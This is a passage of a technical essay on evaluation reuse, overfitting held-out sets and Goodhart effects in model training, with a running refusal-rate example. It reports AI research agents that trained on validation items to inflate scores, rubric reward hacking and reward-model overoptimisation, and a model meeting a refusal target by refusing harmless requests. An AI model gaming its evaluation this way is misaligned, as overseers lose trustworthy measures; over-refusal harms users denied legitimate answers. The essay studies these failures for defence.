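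When data are scarce, setting aside even a good selection set can leave too little for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite work by Lévesque in which a separate selection set made the final choice worse for this reason.

Cross-validation reduces the noise without new items. It divides the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until every part has been the test set. Repeating this with five different divisions takes 25 training runs per configuration, which is practical for small models but rarely for a language model. It also removes the separation between training set and feedback set, since every item is in the training data for most runs. The developer can use it to compare settings, but she still needs untouched data to test the final model.

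A variant that needs less compute evaluates each configuration on one split but draws a new split each time. Schneider and colleagues tested this using ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. Compared with reusing the same split, the chosen configuration came about 0.6 points closer to the best one tried, but its validation score was inflated by 5.5 points more. Different splits make the candidates' errors more independent, so luck raises the highest score more, but one unrepresentative split can no longer skew the entire search. Across all the settings in the data, however, new splits slightly increased overtuning. They may also have hurt the agents on MLE-bench, although those agents also wrote their own evaluation code, and bugs in it could explain much of the damage.

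### Choosing on one sample and valuing on another

Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, analyses a remedy that removes the inflation without any estimate of t. Divide the sample at random into halves A and B. Choose the candidate a* with the highest score on A, and report its score on B. The items in B had no influence on the choice, so the expected value of the reported score, given the choice, is simply the candidate's true value:

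E[score of a* on B] = E[true value of a*] ≤ true value of the best candidate

The reported score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen candidate's true score. On average, it underestimates the true score of the best available candidate whenever a worse one might be chosen.

In the running example, the developer would choose a candidate on 200 prompts and report its score on the other 200. The standard error for the choice rises to 2.1 points, and the winner's expected true lead falls from 1.0 points to 0.8. The reported score is unbiased, but it also has a standard error of 2.1 points. With a reasonable estimate of t, choosing on all 400 prompts and shrinking the result would give a better model.

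Inside a feedback loop, the case for two samples is stronger. Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Taking the maximum favours actions with overestimated values. The update passes that overestimate to the previous state, where it can enter another maximum. If the same bias enters at every update, it can build up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size, or 20 times for γ = 0.95.

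Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and updates one of them at random after each step. To update Q_A, it finds the action a* with the highest value in Q_A but takes that action's value from Q_B:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α[r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

Here α is the step size. The update for Q_B is the same with the two tables swapped. Because the tables learn from different experiences, luck that makes a* look good in Q_A is unlikely to recur in Q_B. Each table learns from only about half the experience, but the agent can use both to choose actions.

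Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best choice is to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. A different step-size schedule reduced this to about $9.60. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner and without significant underestimation.

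A training controller can create a similar loop by storing the winner's score as the record that the next candidate has to beat. In the running example, the record is 93.4%, for a model whose expected score is 91.0%. A new model with an expected score of 92.5% would be an improvement, but it has only about a 27% chance of beating the record on 400 prompts, so the controller will probably discard it and keep the worse model. If the controller tests both models on fresh prompts, the better one wins about three times in four, but every comparison takes 400 new prompts, which few developers can supply for long.

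## Reading the same held-out set many times

New prompts are scarce, so most controllers use the same feedback set in every round. Each score influences which model the controller tests next on the same prompts, which is called *adaptive reuse*. It can cause much larger errors than a single choice among finished candidates, and those errors add to the constant error that a fixed set has from the start.

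### Models fixed in advance and models chosen adaptively

Suppose the developer lists k models before she reads any score. For one model and n independent items graded 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the reading misses the expected score by more than ε to 2exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the k readings misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

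ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

With 200 items and δ = 5%, ε is 10 percentage points for one model, 14 for 100 models and 18 for 10,000. (Hoeffding's inequality holds for every refusal rate, so it gives wider intervals than the earlier formulas when the rate is near 95%.) The worst error grows only like √((log k)/n), so a developer can safely test a long list of models.

This calculation is valid only if the list does not depend on the items, which stops being true once the controller acts on a score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove that the error can then grow like √(k/n), using an attack that needs no knowledge of the task.

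### A majority vote of random guesses

Suppose the feedback set has 200 prompts, and the model should refuse half of them and answer the other half. An attacker who never reads the prompts proceeds as follows:

1. Write 100 lists, each with 200 random guesses of "refuse" or "answer".
2. Get the score of each list. The scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.
3. Invert every list that scored below half, so that 47% becomes 53%.
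4. For each prompt, take the majority vote of the 100 lists.

After step 3, the lists score 52.8% on average, because the typical distance of a score from 50% is √(2/π), or 0.8, standard deviations. Each vote is therefore right with probability 0.528. Over 100 votes, right answers lead wrong ones by 5.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The majority is right whenever this lead is positive, which gives

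reported accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For k = 100 and n = 200, the result is 71%. On any other prompts the vote is still a coin toss, so the true accuracy is 50%. Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring lists instead of inverting them.

| Lists scored | Best single list, 200 items | Majority vote, 200 items | Best single list, 5,000 items | Majority vote, 5,000 items |
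|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 59% | 71% | 52% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 96% | 52% | 64% |

Reporting scores with fewer decimals does not help much. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works even if the scores are accurate only to within about 1/√n, or 7 percentage points for 200 items.

A search that makes many small changes and combines all those that raised the score resembles this procedure, which no developer would use to build a model. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst selecting input variables for a classifier. The data had 10,000 variables, none related to the label, and the training and held-out sets had 10,000 examples each. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set, although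 no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed *Thresholdout* to prevent this. The developer chooses a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each model, the procedure is:

1. Compute the average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If they differ by less than T plus some random noise, return the training score.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out score plus fresh noise, and reduce the budget by one.
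4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

In step 2 the developer learns only that the two scores are close. In step 3 the noise hides the contribution of any single item. This technique comes from differential privacy, which protects individuals in published statistics. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. This holds even if the number of models grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of models that overfit the training set grows more slowly than n².

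In the simulation, with T set to 4 points, Thresholdout estimated the classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points. When 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

A small held-out set has too few items for the guarantee to apply. For 100 models, a tolerance of 10 points, a 5% risk of failure and a budget of one, the theorem as stated requires about 1.4 million items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use. Their own experiment used settings below those the proof requires, but it still had 10,000 held-out examples.

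The refusal controller would also exhaust the budget quickly. A model trained on its refusal examples may refuse nearly all of them but only 90% of new harmful prompts, in which case every round uses up some of the budget. The theorem doesn't require the comparison score to come from the training set, so the developer could use a large set of machine-written prompts instead.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* releases only the best score so far:

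1. Score the new model on the held-out set.
2. If the score beats the record by more than a margin η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and release it as the new record.
3. Otherwise, release the old record again.

Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the record can change only about 1/η times. This limits the number of possible histories, so a bound like the one for a fixed list can cover every model that could result from them. Blum and Hardt prove that the record stays within roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best model's true score. No method can get closer than about √(log k/n), even for models fixed in advance. The guarantee applies only to the record, so the developer doesn't learn how far a rejected model fell short.

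With 200 items and 100 models, the proven error bound is about 57 points even with the best choice of η, too large to be a useful guarantee. In practice the method does much better. Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no choice of margin and accepts a model if its lead exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. They attacked it on 4,000 labels with a vote among the random lists that had set new records. The bias was no larger than the luck expected in the best of k random lists, because each new record makes the next one harder to set. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle machine-learning competition, this version produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary scores.

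Parallel searches weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if each account has its own record, the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who runs ten AI agents on one feedback set should therefore keep a single record for all of them. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes another attack and proposes a new leaderboard algorithm, which the attack damages less than the earlier ones.

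### One-bit answers

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose releasing only whether a candidate passed. Until the first pass, every result is "fail", so a developer could work out in advance which models she would try by assuming each one would fail. The models up to the first pass are therefore in effect a fixed list, and the logarithmic formula applies. Each pass increases the number of possible sequences of models, so the method suits a search that stops after a few successes.

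One bit per model is not safe in itself, since the majority-vote attack uses only whether each list scored above half. What matters is the number N of possible histories, which replaces k in the formula:

ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

If each question asks whether a list scored above half, 100 answers can form 2¹⁰⁰ different histories, and ε is 43 points on 200 items. Fewer histories are possible when each question asks whether the list beat the previous record, because most answers are "no". The first attempt always sets a record, so if there are seven records in 100 attempts, the other six can occur in about 1.1 billion different ways, and ε falls to 25 points.

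Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turn this count into a rule for accepting changes. In their method, REUSE, an AI agent proposes K changes per round and learns only which one, if any, the evaluation accepted. The evaluation compares the new and current systems on the items where they disagree. In round t, after p acceptances, the permitted error for each comparison is

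δ = α/[t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2) C(t − 1, p) Kᵖ⁺¹]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances in the earlier rounds. Summed over all possible histories, these errors come to at most α. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is therefore a real improvement.

The standard of evidence rises over successive rounds. With α = 5%, one candidate per round, 200 prompts, and half of each δ set aside for estimating the size of the gain, a candidate in round 1 needs at least eight disagreements, all in its favour, which is a gain of 4 points. In round 10, after two acceptances, it needs at least 21, or 10.5 points. A refusal model that already scores 90% could not pass then, because it can gain at most 10 points.

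Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest-cover classification task, with a language model proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. REUSE accepted no false improvements, whereas they made up as much as 20.7% of the changes accepted by the comparison methods. Its final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternative. But the evaluation sets had 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and the language model could also get feedback from 20,000 separate development examples. A developer whose only held-out data are 200 prompts has no separate development set to provide that feedback.

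### Replacing the items

Drawing new items for each model removes the dependence entirely, provided that the developer freezes the model first. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this method and divides the permitted error among all candidates and metrics. With 200 fresh prompts for each of 100 models, or 20,000 in total, the bound is the same 14 points calculated for a fixed list, however the controller uses the scores.

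The developer can instead replace only the 20 oldest prompts after each reading, which takes roughly 2,000 new prompts over the run instead of 20,000. No prompt is then used for more than ten readings. The majority vote over 100 lists would score only about 51%, and a vote over the ten latest lists about 53%. Consecutive models can still be compared on the 180 prompts they share, and people who read failures can take them from the retired prompts. The new prompts must come from the same source as the old ones, or a change in difficulty will look like a change in the model.

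### Rewarding progress on a fixed set

In Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, the reward for each round is the fall in the model's loss on a fixed held-out set, and a rise in loss counts as negative reward. They call the set a sealed audit, although it works as a feedback set because its score steers the training. If Êₜ is the loss on the set after round t, the total reward over T rounds is

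(Ê₀ − Ê₁) + (Ê₁ − Ê₂) + … + (Êₜ₌T₋₁ − Êₜ₌T) = Ê₀ − Êₜ₌T

because everything between the first and last losses cancels. Suppose that, for every model the training could reach, the loss on the set is within Δ of the loss on unlimited items of the same kind. The first and last losses can then each be wrong by at most Δ, so the reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however long the run.

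The proof is sound, but bounding Δ is still the hard part. Suppose a refusal controller restarts training with the same seed each round and varies only the share of refusal examples, from 0 to 40% in steps of 0.1 points. It can produce only 401 models, so the formula for a fixed list gives a Δ of 16 points for the refusal rate on 200 prompts, no matter how many rounds it runs. An AI agent that edits the training code can produce far more models, and if some of them have memorised the feedback set, Δ is too large for the bound to be useful.

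Mittal and Gupta also show how the guarantee fails when its conditions do not hold. If the reward counts improvements but ignores losses, a model can earn it repeatedly by forgetting and relearning. In their test, such a reward totaled 1.42 while the true change was −0.07. Scoring the model on data selected during its own training overstated progress by a factor of about 40. Training directly on a set of 24 items produced an apparent gain of 2.39 but a true loss of 1.50.

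They then attacked a 200-item set with 8,000 adaptive queries, repeating the attack 20 times for each way of releasing the score. Here 2Δ was 1.64.

| What the attacker receives | Apparent minus true progress |
|---|---|
| The full score every time | 3.24 |
| The score on a fresh random subsample | 1.37 |
| Scores released by the Ladder | 0.00 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 |
| A single score | 0.00 |

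Mittal and Gupta count subsampling as a success because 1.37 is below 1.64, but subsampling still left 42% of the false progress. The result for rounding must depend on how coarse the rounding is, because Blum and Hardt's attack still works when scores are rounded. With full scores, the attack succeeded in every run on sets of up to 800 items and in none on sets of 3,200 or more.

"Goodhart-resistant" in the title has a narrow meaning. The bound limits how far the score can differ from the same loss measured on more items of the same kind, so it does not cover systematic error.

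### AI research agents with restricted feedback

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, measured how much held-out information AI research agents need. An agent running on Claude Opus repeatedly edited training code, trained a model and used its validation score to decide what to try next, without seeing the validation items. They tested it on eight datasets, covering census records, synthetic gene-expression data, sentence sentiment, two image-classification tasks, image generation, reward modelling and language modelling. The validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 items, except for language modelling, which had five million tokens (words or parts of words). On all eight datasets, the agent's validation scores stayed close to its scores on unused data for up to several hundred iterations.

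Bertran and colleagues suspected that this was because successful strategies are short. They tested this by having a second agent summarise the strategy behind each new best model in at most 64 or 32 tokens. A third agent, which had the training data but neither the validation set nor the first agent's code, followed the summary. With either length, its score was no more than 5% worse than the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The failures were all on the two image-classification tasks. With a blank summary, the third agent did only about as well as the first agent's opening attempt, so the summaries did convey the later improvements. One language-modelling strategy with about 30 non-default choices could be reproduced from a 16-token summary but not from an 8-token one.

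A 32-token summary is too short to hold the answers to thousands of items. The formal bound is still loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound is 20 points for 5,000 items and 98 points for 200.

In a second experiment, the agent was told only whether each model beat the record. It did as well as the agent with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. The numerical scores apparently added little, probably because the useful changes were large enough to set new records.

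One-bit feedback also gives a much tighter bound. With at most T queries, the j-th record can occur in N = C(T − 1, j − 1) different histories. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven records, and divided a 5% error equally among the records. The half-widths at 5,000 items, and the same calculation for 200, are:

| Record | Possible histories | Half-width, 5,000 items | Half-width, 200 items |
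|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points | 11.9 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 19.7 points |
| 7th | about 14 million | 4.7 points | 23.5 points |

A sharper version for scores far from 50% reduced the half-widths in the five classification tasks to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The gaps between validation and unused data were at most 1.9 points, and some intervals did not overlap, which showed that the agent had made real progress. On 200 prompts, if the seventh record is 95%, the true rate could be anywhere from 78% to 99.8% even with the sharper version.

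Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit by letting them read the individual validation items and telling them that their only objective was to maximise the validation score. For some tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unused data. The agents had found that training on the validation items was the easiest way to raise the score.

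These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a 128-token summary. A drop of more than 5% identified all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. A developer can use the same check on an agent's winning training program. The check needs no new prompts, but it needs a clean workspace for the second agent and another training run.

### Why much-reused benchmarks have stayed useful

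Ordinary reuse has done much less damage than the attacks show is possible. In 2019, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Bertran and colleagues recount that models were noticeably less accurate on the new sets, but that improvements on the old sets largely carried over.

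The same year, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants could see their scores on a public test set throughout, while a private set decided the final ranking. Of these competitions, 34 were scored by accuracy, including one with 35,000 submissions. In those 34, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. Even among the top 10% of submissions, overfitting was typically below one point.

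The evidence on AI agents is less consistent. In Bertran and colleagues' study, agents hardly overfitted when they saw only scores, but in He and colleagues' study, self-editing loops overstated their gains at least twofold. *AIRA_2* lists reuse of one validation set among the causes of overfitting in research agents, although using a separate selection set made little difference in that paper.

Blum and Hardt suggest that people mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best, and so behave much like the Ladder without knowing it. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when there are several scores. A model that sets no overall record may still be the best for someone who cares more about one task, so more of the submissions yield new information. The number of items needed grows like log k if the number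 of criteria is fixed, but like √k, as in the general adaptive problem, if the number of criteria itself grows like log k.

Allouah and Duchi tested this on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their attack used random rules that sent each prompt to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the attacker saw only new highest overall scores, it came first on the reused data but not on unused data in 49% of trials. When it saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission dominated, the rate rose to 95%. The attacks took thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. For the refusal controller, combining the results on harmful and harmless prompts into one score with fixed weights is safer than showing them separately.

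The short-description explanation is more convincing for AI agents, because Bertran and colleagues tested it directly and it correctly predicted which gains would disappear. Two other explanations they review may also contribute. Models trained in similar ways make similar mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. Tasks with many classes are harder to attack, because a wrong guess does not reveal the right answer.

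### From thousands of items to hundreds

This evidence comes mainly from large sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. They treat several competitions with very small test sets as outliers, including one with a public set of 90 examples and two with private sets of 100 and 209. This is fair in a study of typical competitions, since noise alone can produce large gaps on such small sets, but the study therefore provides little evidence about whether a set of a few hundred items can be reused safely.

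The stress test includes small validation sets (200 items for CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet), but the agents could also read the items and were told to maximise the score. The test therefore cannot show what happens when an agent sees only scores on 200 items.

The explanations do not all apply equally well to a small held-out set. If two models disagree on 5% of prompts, a one-point gain is about 4.5 standard errors on 10,000 prompts but only 0.6 on 200. A developer who reacts to one-point gains is therefore responding to clear improvements on the larger set but mostly to noise on the smaller one. Strategies may have equally short descriptions on a small set, but the bound for a given description length is five times as wide at 200 items as at 5,000. The explanation based on many classes does not apply at all, because a model either refuses or answers.

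Similarity between models still limits the effect of luck. If every candidate disagrees with the starting model on at most 10 of the 200 prompts, luck can raise a candidate's score at most five percentage points above the starting model's, however many candidates the controller tries.

The good record of large benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a set of 200 prompts stays reliable over hundreds of readings. The bounds do not show that such a set will fail either, since they allow for the worst possible search. For a simple controller, the developer can reduce the risk by restricting what the readings can change. If the controller may choose only whole percentages from 2% to 10% for the share of refusal examples, and always restarts training with the same seed, it can reach only nine models. The bound is then 12 points however often it reads the set, compared with 10 for a single model.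 An agent that can rewrite the training program has no comparable limit, so the developer needs to confirm its gains on prompts that have had no influence on the run.

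## Telling a noisy measure from a wrong one

Checking a gain on unused prompts guards against luck and memorisation, but it cannot show whether the score measures the wrong thing. A developer with a high feedback score therefore needs to test the same model twice more, once on new items of the same kind and once with a measure closer to the target.

### Two gaps

1. Freeze the model and note its feedback score, y.
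2. Score it on fresh items from the same source, with the same grader and settings. Call the result F. A drop from y to F points to sampling error in the feedback set, including anything the search has gained by using the set repeatedly.
3. Score the model on a measure closer to the target. Call the result H. The gap F − H estimates the systematic error, or at least the part that the closer measure can detect.

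Going straight from y to H would give only the sum of the two gaps, which call for different remedies.

Suppose the developer obtains 400 new harmful prompts from the source of the original 200 and writes a harmless look-alike for each. Her closer measure is the share of pairs in which the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. She tests two models that both reached the 95% goal:

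| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback prompts refused (y) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Fresh harmful prompts refused (F) | 352 of 400 (88%) | 372 of 400 (93%) |
| Pairs handled correctly (H) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| First gap, y − F | 7 points | 2 points |
| Second gap, F − H | 3 points | 23 points |

Model A's problem is mostly a noisy or overused feedback set. If the 200 prompts were an ordinary random sample for this model, the first gap would have a standard error of 2.6 points, so a 7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should replace the feedback prompts and use 88% as the refusal rate. For model B, the first gap is only about one standard error.

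Model B met the goal partly by refusing harmless requests. Because F and H use the same harmful prompts, the second gap is the share of pairs in which the model refused both requests, which is 92 of 400, or 23% (95% interval about 19% to 27%). More harmful prompts would not help, so the developer has to change what the controller reads, for example by adding look-alikes to the feedback set.

The first gap can also arise because the fresh prompts are harder. To check this, the developer can score the run's starting model, which no reading had influenced, on both sets. If it scores 86% on the held-out set and 81% on the fresh prompts, then about five of model A's seven points existed before the controller acted, and only about two came from selection and reuse. The starting model also provides a baseline for the second gap. If it refused both requests in 4% of pairs, then 19 of model B's 23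 points appeared during the run.

A constant systematic error does no harm when the controller only ranks models. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding the same constant to every true score leaves the order unchanged. This error does matter when the controller uses a fixed target score such as 95%. An error that grows during training can reverse the ranking.

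### Grading errors and omissions

The second gap can come from a grader that misapplies the criteria or from criteria that leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes. They trained models on medical and science questions, using a language model to judge each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. A panel of three stronger models then judged the same answers against the same rubrics, so any disagreement came from the judging. Strong judges also compared answers without a rubric, which could reveal faults the rubric did not cover.

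With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, grading errors grew during training. All three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that the judge newly counted as met at each checkpoint, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or merely touched on its topic. With a more accurate training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

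The better judge did not fix the omissions. Judges given the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

For the refusal model, the developer can ask people to regrade a sample of the fresh answers before turning to the look-alikes. If the judge counted 100 answers as refusals and people find that five of them complied, nearly five points of a 93% refusal rate are grading error, before allowing for any refusals the judge missed.

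### Why the systematic error can grow

Training favours any change that raises the score, whether or not it helps with the target. Suppose the chat model assigns each request an alarm level and refuses when the level exceeds a threshold. The levels are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless look-alikes. If the two levels in a pair are independent, lowering the threshold has these effects:

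| Threshold | Harmful refused (proxy) | Harmless answered | Both right (target) | Systematic error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 64.5% | 4.6 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 70.8% | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% | 28.8 |
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 48.9 |
| −0.5 | 99.4% | 30.9% | 30.7% | 68.7 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 makes the model refuse 15 more of every hundred harmful requests and 9 more of every hundred harmless ones. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds only 4 harmful requests and 19 harmless ones. The proxy rises throughout, but the target peaks and then falls. A goal of 95% on the proxy puts this model well past the peak, with 61% of pairs right. Training the model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests would raise both scores, but a controller that uses only the refusal rate cannot distinguish that improvement from a lower threshold.

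*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of the same pattern. In the small decision problems it studies, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) is a point inside a many-sided solid, and each reward function is a direction. If the true reward increases to the north and the proxy to the north-east, a walker heading north-east increases both until a wall running slightly south of east blocks the way. Following the wall eastwards still increases the proxy, but it also takes the walker south, which lowers the true reward. Each further wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of losing true reward grows as optimisation continues.

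The loss is not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues varied the environment, the rewards and the strength of optimisation, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes other possible curves, including steady improvement, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

### Reward models optimised too far

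The best-known measurements of this effect come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Asking people to rate answers throughout such a run is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

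They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The fitted curves for the gain in gold score were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

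reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The decline can take many samples, because the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows slowly with n. If the peak came at 100 samples, the gain would disappear only at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

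Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before the gold score fell. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted preferences hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. The threshold may differ for current models, but the result suggests that it is risky to optimise against a grader trained on a few hundred labelled answers.

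Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because with such noise a higher proxy score would still predict a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Their experiment leaves out another source of error, the difference between what human raters mark as better and what people really want.

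Later work extends these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. In their theoretical model, with M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best possible gain grows roughly like

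√(min(log M, K))

Optimising beyond about log M therefore brings no further benefit and may make results worse. Collecting more data also helps little, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only about 40%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. Returns therefore diminish strongly, but the exact formula remains uncertain.

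The same rise and fall occurs with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and regularly scored it on a separate benchmark with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could shift its curve but could not make one curve fall while the other rose. The direction of the two curves is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap, although a judge whose errors change with the model's style could still mislead.

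Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion is not always rewarded. Late in training, leaving out about half raised the average score from the stronger judge from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the science runs, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric.

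### When to stop

If the target rises before it falls, the developer can try to stop near the peak. The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty only had the effect of stopping earlier, because the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it.

Distance from the original model is also an unreliable guide to when to stop. In the legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward*, which lasted 476 steps, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence at step 45 was still only about 0.007. By the end of the run, the model had lost 43 percentage points on a larger held-out set. The damage was large enough for 84 questions to give an early warning.

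Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometry. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the current step is at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward can fall once that sum exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ < sin θ. The developer can compute cos φ without knowing the true reward, because it equals the proxy's gain per unit of movement divided by the maximum possible gain per unit. If θ is 30°, she stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below half its maximum.

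In the paper's experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward. But it usually stops training too soon, because it has to guard against the worst reward function within the angle θ. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection. It also requires knowing how often the model takes each action in each state, which a developer can only approximate for a large model.

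Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that is easier to compute for language models. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the model is to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. Across four runs, this signal correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or nearly so, so it was useless for deciding when to stop.

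A developer who has a closer measure can monitor it directly. *EvalStop* (2026) ends a run after a set number of consecutive declines on a downstream evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. It mistakenly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, but the training curves were simulated. With a small evaluation set, a rule like this can easily respond to noise. If a model's quality is constant and its readings are independent, three declines in a row occur somewhere in 20 readings about 47% of the time. A paired comparison of the best and latest checkpoints is a safer basis for stopping. With either method, the closer measure counts as feedback.

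### An automated search that changed its own goal

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that noticed a misleading score during a search. The agents, built at Amazon, trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public competition on reasoning puzzles. In each round, one agent repeated the baseline and seven tried different changes to the data or training. Another agent then read the results and wrote the search instructions for the next round.

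| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

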